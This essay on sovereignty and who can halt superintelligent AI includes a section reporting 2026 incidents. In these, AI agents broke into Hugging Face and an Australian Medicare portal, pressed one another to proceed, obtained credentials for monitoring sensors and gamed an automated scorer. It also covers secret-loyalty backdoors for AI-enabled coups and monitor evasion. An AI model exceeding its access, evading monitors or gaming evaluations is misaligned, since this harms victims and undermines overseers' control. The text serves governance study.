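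This dispute matters little for a theory of authority. The engineers at the data centre need to know whether the commission's order is valid, and they can find that out without deciding whether the commission has beliefs. Pettit notes that Austin thought groups were subjects "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion", but Austin still allowed that an assembly could be sovereign. The claim that only an agent can make a decision is therefore too strong. A binding decision needs a procedure that people recognise, and a series of decisions needs one that keeps them reasonably consistent.

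### A crowd that could organise itself

On 11 September 2001 hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93. The passengers were mostly strangers. They learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown planes into buildings, and according to calls from the plane they voted on whether to fight back. The passengers attacked the cockpit about half an hour after the hijacking began. Everyone on board died, but the plane never reached its target in Washington.

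So a crowd can sometimes organise itself very quickly, even if it was not an agent before. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) define a demos, the people of a democracy, as a collection of individuals that has a suitable rule of membership and could organise itself democratically to function like a state. It need not have done so yet, but there must be a feasible way for it to do so from the present situation. In their view, Iraq's population lacked this capacity just after the invasion of 2003, as did Yugoslavia's while the country was breaking up, whereas Europe's population had come closer to having it over the previous century.

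All of humanity could be the demos for global issues, because the decisions may affect everyone. But the philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that people belong to one community of fate only if they care about each other's fate. If the test is who is affected, everyone alive should have a say over superintelligence, while a test of shared identity might leave the decision to each nation. We cannot ask the people which test is right, because we would first have to know who they are.

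If humanity is a demos in this sense, it is more than a crowd even before it has an institution. But being able to acquire authority does not yet give it authority, just as a medical student who could qualify as a doctor may not yet prescribe drugs. Humanity could instead claim a right to found its own institution and to reject one that somebody else imposed.

Humanity could also lose the capacity to act together. The roughly 40 passengers and crew on Flight 93 could talk to one another without the hijackers' permission. Billions of people would need working communications, and whoever controlled those could prevent the people, Hobbes's "sleeping sovereign", from acting.

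### Holders that the argument leaves out

The conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true, because a single person can hold final authority instead of an organised group. The president of the United States, for example, can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's vote. One person can decide fast and never faces the discursive dilemma, although their judgments can be consistent and still be wrong.

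An AI system could also meet List's three conditions, and he suggests that we could see group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend human control, because if authority needed only an agent with consistent views and the ability to act on them, a superintelligent system would qualify more easily than the United Nations does.

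List distinguishes intentional agents from moral agents, which can also reason about what they ought to do. He thinks that some artificial systems might eventually bear responsibility and have limited rights, as companies do. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had built them to be moral agents or someone else had accepted liability for their actions. None of this would give an AI system a right to rule. Anyone who argues that humans should keep authority still needs a premise about who is entitled to decide, because no definition of agency provides one.

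Some procedures settle a fundamental question and leave nobody in office afterwards. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution opened in Philadelphia in May 1787 and broke up in September. State conventions then voted on the draft, and each dissolved when it finished. By June 1788 nine states had ratified, enough to bring the Constitution into force among them. In 1795 no body held the power to ratify, so nobody could have seized that power by taking over an institution.

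Ireland combined two such procedures. From 2016 a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a chair considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended removing it. In a 2018 referendum, voters agreed by about two to one. Permanent officials kept the electoral register and counted the ballots, but the decision belonged to the voters.

A referendum can settle only the question on the ballot paper. In 2016 British voters chose by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, but the ballot did not cover the terms. By March 2019 the House of Commons had twice rejected the government's agreement with the EU and had voted against leaving without one. On 27 March it rejected all eight alternatives put to a vote. Parliament approved a set of terms only after a general election that December. If humanity voted to keep superintelligence under control, somebody would still have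 to work out what that meant for a particular system, probably in much less time than Parliament took.

People who can use a referendum or call a convention do not have unlocated authority, because the procedure is its locus.

In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a short 2026 workshop paper, Inoue classifies possible futures by the number of rulers. The scheme comes from Aristotle, who also asked whether the rulers served the common good or themselves. Inoue treats a singleton as the rule of one, and competing states or companies as the rule of a few. The rule of many is an "ecosystem" in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another.

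| Possible holder of final authority | In the argument above | In Inoue's classification |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Left out | Rule of one |
| One AI system | Left out | Rule of one |
| One organisation | An organised group | Rule of one |
| Several competing states or companies | Organised groups, each with its own authority | Rule of a few |
| A network of people, companies and AI systems | Depends on how organised it is | Rule of many |
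| A referendum or convention | Left out | No separate place |
| Unorganised humanity | Nobody | No place |

Inoue's scheme allows for a single AI ruler, a possibility the argument does not cover. The scheme also counts an organisation with a superintelligent system as one ruler, however many people work there, which makes sense only if a group can act as one agent.

The ecosystem is harder to classify. Inoue describes its relationships as forming spontaneously. If its members had some way of voting, they would rule together. If they only adjusted to one another, as buyers and sellers do, nobody would rule, and the result might resemble what Arendt called rule by Nobody. Inoue acknowledges that good results depend on collective decision methods that work, and calls the alternative mob rule. But if a network has no such methods, no mob rules it either. Classifying systems by the number of rulers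 assumes that somebody rules, which is the point in dispute.

### Can a whole constitution be sovereign?

Bodin denied that a country with several powerful institutions and no supreme one could have a sovereign. Pettit argues in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy* that a state with many independent centres of power can still have a sovereign, and that in a democracy this sovereign is the people.

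Pettit uses "the people" to mean either the individual citizens or a single corporate body. He argues that a constitution that gives individual citizens roughly equal power makes the corporate people sovereign. Neither the parliament nor the courts nor the president holds that sovereignty alone. He is replying to populists who argue that the people cannot exercise power themselves, so it should be concentrated in one elected leader or assembly.

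*The Elusive Sovereign* compares this view with those of Hart and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. They agreed with Bodin that a state with divided powers has no sovereign, but thought it could still be a state. Kelsen wanted to abandon the concept of sovereignty.

Pettit explains clearly how a people can be sovereign although no single body holds its sovereignty. In his account, the people act through elections, courts and legislatures, and would have no way to act if all of these disappeared. He also limits his argument to sovereignty within a state, and humanity has no constitution like a state's. His argument therefore gives little support to the view that humanity would stay sovereign over AI with no institutions at all.

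Critics also object that dispersing power among institutions lets too many of them block a decision. Pettit thinks this objection is wrong, as are the objections that dispersed power destroys sovereignty and democratic control. Whether gridlock would be a problem for an AI shutdown depends on whether a single body can order the shutdown or can only veto it.

### Legal, political and popular sovereignty

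Whether unlocated authority is coherent depends on which kind of sovereignty people claim for it.

Two groups might send conflicting orders to a data centre in humanity's name, one to halt the system and the other to keep it running. If no body or procedure can decide for humanity, neither order is valid. Unlocated legal sovereignty would be a right to make final law without any way to make it, which is a contradiction. People can consistently say, with Hart, that nobody is legally sovereign, but they cannot also claim that humanity is legally sovereign.

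Political sovereignty is about whose will prevails, so humanity can have it only if humanity has a will. Suppose pollsters asked everyone alive the commission's three questions and found the same pattern, with two thirds thinking the system was dangerous, two thirds thinking a halt would be lawful, and one third wanting to halt it. A campaigner could cite the majorities on danger and lawfulness to claim that humanity supported a halt, and the company could cite the majority who did not want a halt to claim that humanity opposed it.

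This cannot happen if agreement is wide enough. When more than three quarters of people think the system is dangerous and more than three quarters think a halt is lawful, fewer than half can reject at least one claim, so more than half accept both. With three conditions instead of two, the threshold rises to five sixths. It therefore makes sense to speak of humanity's will where nearly everyone agrees, for instance that AI systems should not kill them, but much less sense where people dispute a decision about one system. List and Koenig-Archibugi add that an observer might correctly see a general will in a population too divided to carry it out.

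Popular sovereignty does not need an institutional holder, because it concerns where a government's right to rule comes from. Someone can coherently claim that any institution with power over superintelligence must get its authority from humanity, even if no such institution exists yet.

The history of the deep seabed shows how much a claim on behalf of humanity can do without an institution to enforce it. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the "common heritage of mankind", but nobody managed it on mankind's behalf until the International Seabed Authority was established in 1994. In the meantime, the United States and several other countries passed laws to license their own mining companies. No company mined the deep seabed commercially in those years, though high costs and low metal prices explain that better than the declaration does.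 The declaration gave negotiators a principle on which to build an institution, but did not authorize anyone to stop a company from mining.

### Who can change course

*Who Can Change Course?* poses a question that is easier to check than who is sovereign. It asks whether a warning can still change a decision after an institution has committed itself to a technology, and sets out five conditions. Institutions must:

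- recognise relevant knowledge and retain it;
- pass it on to other institutions;
- protect people who raise serious objections;
- give someone the authority to correct the decision;
- keep a workable alternative.

In the shutdown case, the engineers would have to record what they had seen and report it to the regulator without losing their jobs. The regulator would have to give a reasoned response and be able to carry it out. Hospitals and power companies that relied on the system would need another way to operate.

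Two imaginary hospitals show how this can fail. In one, an oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, but the hospital cannot safely treat patients without it. In the other, switching to a different system would be easy, but nobody is responsible for considering a well-founded complaint about the present one or for deciding to switch.

Humanity without institutions would be in much the same position as the hospital that ignores complaints. Millions of people might know that a superintelligent system was dangerous and be able to live without it, but nobody would have a duty to answer them. But the conditions do not require one supreme body. According to the review, the authority to respond "need not be a single national institution" and could lie with a manager, a purchasing office or a regulator. A world regulator with unquestioned final authority would still fail if the electricity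 grid could not run without the system.

The review treats a clause that lets a hospital end its contract as weak evidence that the hospital could leave in practice. It gives much more weight to a tested transfer of records, a funded plan for continuing care and staff who can work without the system. A cancelled system doesn't prove that anyone responded to a warning, since the hospital may have cancelled it to save money. A decision to keep a system can meet the conditions as long as the authority gives its reasons and can reconsider.

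No one has measured these capacities for whole countries. On the International Monetary Fund's 2023 AI preparedness index, the United States scored about 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64. As the review points out, such scores describe resources and general conditions, so they do not show whether a warning would reach someone who could act on it, or whether a public service could manage without its supplier.

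### How much of the dispute is about words

Pettit and Hart could agree about which of a country's laws were valid, which court had the last word and how citizens could amend the constitution. Pettit would still say that the people were sovereign, and Hart would say that nobody was. Their disagreement is largely verbal, because settling it would not change any official's orders. The same is true when people who agree about how a referendum works argue over whether to call it an institution.

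People who say that humanity has lost its authority over AI and people who say that it has lost only control may agree on the facts and differ only in what they mean by "authority". The Baltic peoples, for example, kept their authority under Soviet rule if the word means a right, but lost it if the word means a right that someone can exercise now.

A moral disagreement may remain even after everyone agrees on what the terms mean. Some people would say that a right disappears once nobody can use it, and others that it lasts as long as there are people who could hold it. The answer would matter if people regained power after decades under a superintelligent system and had to decide whether the property transfers and treaties it had made still bound them. Only an argument about what rights are for could settle the disagreement.

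People also disagree about a practical question, whether they could organise themselves in time if their institutions failed, and this can be tested. Governments could rehearse a halt on a test system. They could measure how long a warning took to reach someone with authority, send the engineers two conflicting orders to see which they followed, and repeat the exercise without any help from AI. They could also remove the responsible official without notice and see whether anyone else could issue an order that the engineers accepted. If improvised groups regularly managed this within hours, the case for a permanent authority would be weaker. If they failed even with engineers who wanted to help, it would be unwise to expect them to succeed against a system that was trying to stop them.

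## Who was able to stop or restrain AI systems in 2026

Several real incidents in 2026 were rough versions of such a test. No single body had final authority over AI, so companies, governments and victims each used whatever rights and abilities they already had. The systems were far from superintelligent, and their developers could stop them by ordinary means once somebody decided to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

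OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, most heavily from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, and its staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company also reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

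Hugging Face had the authority to clear its own servers, but it could not stop the OpenAI evaluation that the attack came from. OpenAI could have stopped it but did not know that it needed to. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start halting evaluation runs, eight days after the heaviest part of the attack began. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

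OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the runs. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet when they should not have had access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a later security incident, on 5 July, did not understand how significant this was. They made repairs and let the evaluations resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, 22 days before OpenAI began to stop the runs, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could go on.

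On 27 June, OpenAI had a warning, the authority to stop the evaluation and a working way to do it, but its staff did not understand what they were looking at. *Who Can Change Course?* warns about this kind of failure, in which one part of an institution knows something important and does not pass it on to the people who decide.

OpenAI's account quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another held back for the same reason until a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The people responsible for the agents took weeks to settle such questions, which the agents settled among themselves in minutes.

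Hugging Face's investigation is the best evidence from the year in favour of spreading AI capabilities widely. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. In hours it did work that would usually take days, without needing another company's permission. (The same openness would make such a model very hard to recall if it turned out to be dangerous.)

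Other institutions became involved only after the attack had ended, too late to restrain the agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published an independent analysis in August, but they did so at OpenAI's request and covered only 7 to 13 July. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena that month, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The attorneys general might still punish someone for this incident or deter the next one.

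### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked its requests several times. Services Australia had clear authority over who could see its files but could not keep the agent out.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released on 23 November, the company had noted the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about 55 of those days and knew about it for the other 29.

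Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency took five days to inform the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but some of it was inside the government.

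Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He accepted that it should have spoken sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

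The harm was small. OpenAI said its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In September the deputy prime minister described the agents' contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state sites.

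Once they knew about the incident, Australian officials used their existing powers to open a forensic investigation, seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and set up a taskforce led by the prime minister's department. The government also considered making companies report such incidents, and planned legislation for 2027. It had no access to the US systems that had run the agent, and by September there was no ongoing activity to stop.

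### The order against Fable 5

The fastest outside intervention of the year concerned Fable 5, a model that had not attacked anyone. Anthropic released it for general use on 9 June as a version of its Mythos model with more safeguards. The company had told the US government about the release several times and heard no objection.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

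Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

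The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often used this power to keep chip-making equipment from particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. An executive order that spring had set up a government system for reviewing new models before release, but taking part was voluntary.

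Outsiders cannot settle whether the order was justified as long as the government keeps its evidence secret. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the response was "way out of line" with what the research had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the warning seriously.

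The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

The case shows that one government can take a leading AI model away from its users within a day, at least when the developer is based in its territory and obeys. The order did not require Anthropic to delete the model or stop developing others. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so the case does not show whether anyone could halt a system if its developer refused.

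### When developers stopped themselves

On 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that one part of the pause, on trial-and-error training for models it meant to deploy, had lasted two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

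In the same weeks, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI reacted much faster the next time. One of its research models gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The company later said that it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun on the day of the escape. Press accounts gave different reasons for the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' activity on government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) linked it to the research model's escape.

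OpenAI also decided by itself when training was safe enough to resume. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

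OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it had caused any known harm. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped plans to release the model publicly in October because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Miotti recounts in Persuasion that Anthropic had made a similar choice in April, when it kept Mythos from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks.

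Shelving a model's release protects customers and the people they might use it to harm. It gives less protection against what the model does inside the company. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### How long each response took

| Case | Who noticed | Who had the right to act | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face saw the attack; OpenAI later found the source | Hugging Face on its own servers; OpenAI over its agents | Both | Hugging Face contained it by 16 July; OpenAI began stopping runs 8 days after 11 July |
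| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Services Australia over its portal; OpenAI over its agent | OpenAI sent a warning; the government investigated | About 55 days to notice, 84 to warn |
| Fable 5 | Amazon | The Commerce Department, probably under export law; Anthropic | Anthropic, on the government's order | About 1 day from Amazon's call |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, after the July attack | OpenAI | OpenAI | Public 29 days after it traced the attack |
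| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | The same day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal testers | OpenAI | OpenAI | Before release |

The "right to act" column lists those who could lawfully stop the system or shut it out at the time. A court might also have ordered OpenAI to halt an evaluation, but only if someone had known about it and brought a case.

### Powers on paper

Some formal powers that governments held or announced in 2026 were stronger than this record suggests. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

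The Commission could use these powers to do openly, under a published law, much of what the US government did to Fable 5 with a private letter. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that a company has not yet put on the market. It probably would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even if the attack had come a month later.

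American states can also impose duties on developers, and Illinois's SB 315 is one such measure. But a state acts through its own officials and courts, and those who responded to the Hugging Face attack used ordinary investigative powers, which are slow by design.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor inside OpenAI might have understood the May and June warnings sooner than the staff did, but would still have needed the company's agreement to stop anything.

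The United States and China also agreed in late September to open a channel for AI incidents. It could matter a great deal if one country's system attacked the other and both governments had to work out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The channel would not have helped in the Medicare case, where the missing message was from a company to a government agency.

Supporters of a ban wanted governments to act before anyone built a superintelligent system. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, with backing from several parties, to prohibit superintelligence and require the United Kingdom to press for an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation promoted the bill, wrote that more than 70 parliamentarians soon asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's support. In the United States,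 Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation with the same aim.

These bills would not have given anyone new power over the systems in the table, because none of those systems was superintelligent. The bills are meant to prevent a later danger, and a power to halt dangerous systems that already exist would need a separate law.

### Did scattered authority work?

People who favour divided authority can cite these cases. OpenAI's staff overlooked several warnings, but Hugging Face caught the intruder with its own tools, without waiting for anyone else. Amazon reported a problem in a product made by a company it had invested in. Australia's parliament publicly questioned an American executive, and outside researchers read the agents' reasoning and published what they found. If there had been only a single regulator, and it had missed what OpenAI missed in June, nobody else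 might have been watching.

Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own servers, and they could still try elsewhere. OpenAI's account says they turned back to the company's internal networks from 13 to 19 July. This shows a limit of the argument, because the calculation about five supervisory bodies counted each vote to halt towards stopping the system everywhere.

The sceptical reading is based on who ended each episode. Every time agents went where they should not, their developer ultimately stopped the runs, and it learned of the problem from its own alert or review. Outsiders mostly found out from the developer. The Fable 5 order is the only entry in the table that forced a developer to do something it had refused. It applied to a released product, and no outside body halted a training run or an internal evaluation.

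"By choice" may give outsiders slightly too little credit. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny when it paused in August, and it may have hoped to head off regulation. The Alabama subpoena came the following week, so it cannot explain that pause. OpenAI's leaders later complained that the September pause had set them back against competitors. When pausing is voluntary, a company can decide to stop doing it if the competitive disadvantage becomes too great.

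On balance, the sceptics describe more accurately who could halt a system, though the defenders of division do better on who could notice one. Several independent bodies did notice, without a superior telling them to. The main things they lacked were prompt information from developers and a right to stop unreleased systems. Governments could supply both without creating one supreme body, for instance by requiring developers to report within days and letting more than one regulator order a temporary halt.

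An advocate of single authority could point out that the only outside halt came quickly because one government could give one company an order. It also came quickly because the government did not have to show anyone its evidence first.

### Why superintelligence would be a different test

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. It ended the runs and quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresees agents that nobody could switch off at any one location, because their weights would be spread across many. A company's right to shut down its own computers might do little to stop such agents.

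The agents were also not trying to escape human control for good. METR and Redwood concluded that most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Even so, Axios reported that agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool on 19 July. OpenAI still received an alert about unusual activity that day. A more capable system whose main goal was to stay hidden might have disabled the sensors first.

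The year's cases tested little of the problem. None meets the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher adopts. He proposes three classes of response for situations where people could still regain control, though at extreme cost. The mildest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches. The next includes shutting down networks and denying a system computing power on a larger scale, and the most severe includes cutting off electricity and factories. OpenAI's response in July stayed within the mildest class, so it did not test whether governments could agree on the other two.

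He also distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. A contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, which restart when people relax the restrictions. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days because it had repaired its own environments, but those repairs would not have affected any copies its model might have hidden elsewhere.

Some incidents could run faster than people can make decisions, as Gruetzemacher notes. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and Services Australia lost no patient records, so delays of eight or 84 days were embarrassing but tolerable. A superintelligent system might do irreversible harm in the first hour.

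Because of these differences, the long delays of 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence than the eventual recoveries of how institutions would handle a more capable system. Institutions that take weeks to notice a weak system will probably do no better against one that hides more skilfully, but they may be unable to stop a strong system even if they can stop a weak one.

The delays are not conclusive either, because people learn. OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping its agents in July and less than a day to pause in September. Its review of past behaviour used about 7,000 dedicated AI chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said that alignment work, meaning work on getting models to act as people intend, now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power. Whether institutions could keep learning fast enough depends on how suddenly AI becomes more capable and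 whether anyone could still correct the first serious failure.

### What would settle more

OpenAI may already have the most useful new evidence. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. For each case, the company could publish when the activity happened, when it noticed, when it told the organisation and whether the organisation already knew. Researchers could then see whether 84 days was typical and how often outsiders notice such activity themselves. They now have two well-documented cases, both selected because they attracted attention.

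A later record would be better evidence of authority if it included a halt that the developer opposed. The Commission might order a company to withdraw a model, and the company might appeal while the model was still running. Observers could time each step and see whether the order took effect outside Europe. A developer might also have to convince an outside body to let it restart training. That would show whether the body could understand the system well enough to refuse. The record should also include false alarms, since a regulator that often halts safe systems will soon lose support.

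The small number of incidents will still make it hard to estimate how often institutions fail. Suppose several institutions faced independent incidents of similar difficulty and stopped every one in time. After five successes, their failure rate could still be 45%, since institutions with that rate would stop five incidents in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. Waiting for 300 serious incidents would be dangerous, so much of the evidence will have to come from drills in which the people on call do not know that the emergency is staged.

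## Whether a single authority can be kept from capture

An agency that could halt a superintelligent system over its developer's objections would attract anyone who wanted that power for themselves. The main objection to a single authority is that whoever captured it would hold all human authority over such systems, and no other body would have the right or the power to take it back.

How much someone would gain by capturing the authority depends on what it does. Someone who took over an inspectorate could block a necessary halt or shut down a rival's system on a pretext, but would not have a superintelligent system of their own. If the authority were a joint laboratory protected by a ban on outside work, they would control the only one in existence. The risk of capture is therefore most serious for the joint laboratory, which is also the design that would do most to end a race.

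### Coups that need few accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Meanwhile, 190 members of parliament got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

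Yoon needed hundreds of people to obey him at once, and enough of them hesitated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country without that kind of help. They describe three routes:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement can look like an ordinary way to save money.
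- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build an AI system trains it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. Because a whole workforce of AI systems can descend from a few compromised ones, a single hidden change could reach the army, the tax office and the AI regulator. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the likeliest to do this.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. The systems could also find weaknesses in a constitution, so that much of the takeover would be legal.

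A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. If each person involved has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot with 200 people has about a 2% chance of staying secret (0.98²⁰⁰), while a plot with five people has about a 90% chance. Real plotters recruit people they trust, so the figure for 200 people is probably too low, but they are still less likely to be exposed if machines do most of the work.

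An AI soldier could in principle refuse illegal orders more reliably than human soldiers, many of whom have carried out coups and massacres. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. But whoever can change the systems' instructions could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas Yoon had no way to retrain his soldiers overnight.

### When one group is far ahead

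A group with a large enough lead in AI might be able to take control without infiltrating any institution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that the first group to reach that point improves fastest and pulls further ahead. They expect the leader then to develop weapons and cyberattacks that could disable every opponent with little loss to itself, giving it what they call a decisive strategic advantage.

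The leader's own country would not be safe from it either. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides the existing political and military authorities. An engineer or a foreign hacker could stage one by planting a backdoor, a hidden way to take command of the system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a simple model of how a small lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy might have size eᵗ at time t. A rival one unit of time ahead has size eᵗ⁺¹, so it is always about 2.7 times as large. If growth itself speeds up, so that the size is e to the power t², the ratio between the two becomes:

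e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is then about 20 times the follower's size at t = 1, about 150 times at t = 2 and about 1,100 times at t = 3, although the follower is never more than one unit of time behind.

The model assumes that the follower cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has learned. A much larger economy does not guarantee victory over a country with nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that AI could disable a large nuclear arsenal. Amadori and colleagues also survey experts who expect AI to automate work without giving any country such an advantage, and others who expect rapid progress but doubt that the leader could control its own system.

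A joint laboratory with a ban on similar work elsewhere would have a decisive lead by design, so only its internal safeguards would protect everyone else from the people who ran it.

People might use AI to seize power before any AI could seize it alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that AI systems could take over more easily if they were helping people who already had considerable power. A more capable system built later would not necessarily restore the old balance of power, because those people would control it too.

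One kind of capture could also lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who attempted such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and would have few people to monitor it.

### When the overseer cannot judge

Members of parliament usually know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can still see whether prices are stable, question the bank's governor in public and refuse to reappoint her. Rost uses central banks to illustrate the three parts of accountability, which are that overseers can see what an institution does, make it justify its decisions and punish it for bad ones. If one of these is weak, the others can compensate, so a governor who explains her decisions badly can still lose her job.

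Rost argues that all three would weaken together if the institution were a superintelligent system. Its overseers could not follow its reasoning, tell a good justification from a bad one, or know when it deserved punishment. He believes that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

More openness would solve only part of the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits. The developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if they had been allowed to see it. With a superintelligent system, people might be unable to follow the reasoning even if they could see every step.

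Oversight becomes oversight in name only when the overseer is as likely to approve a bad proposal as a good one. Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, one of which is harmful. A competent overseer rejects harmful proposals 90% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time. An overseer who understands nothing rejects 5% of each kind.

| | Competent overseer | Nominal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposals rejected | 5.9% | 5% |
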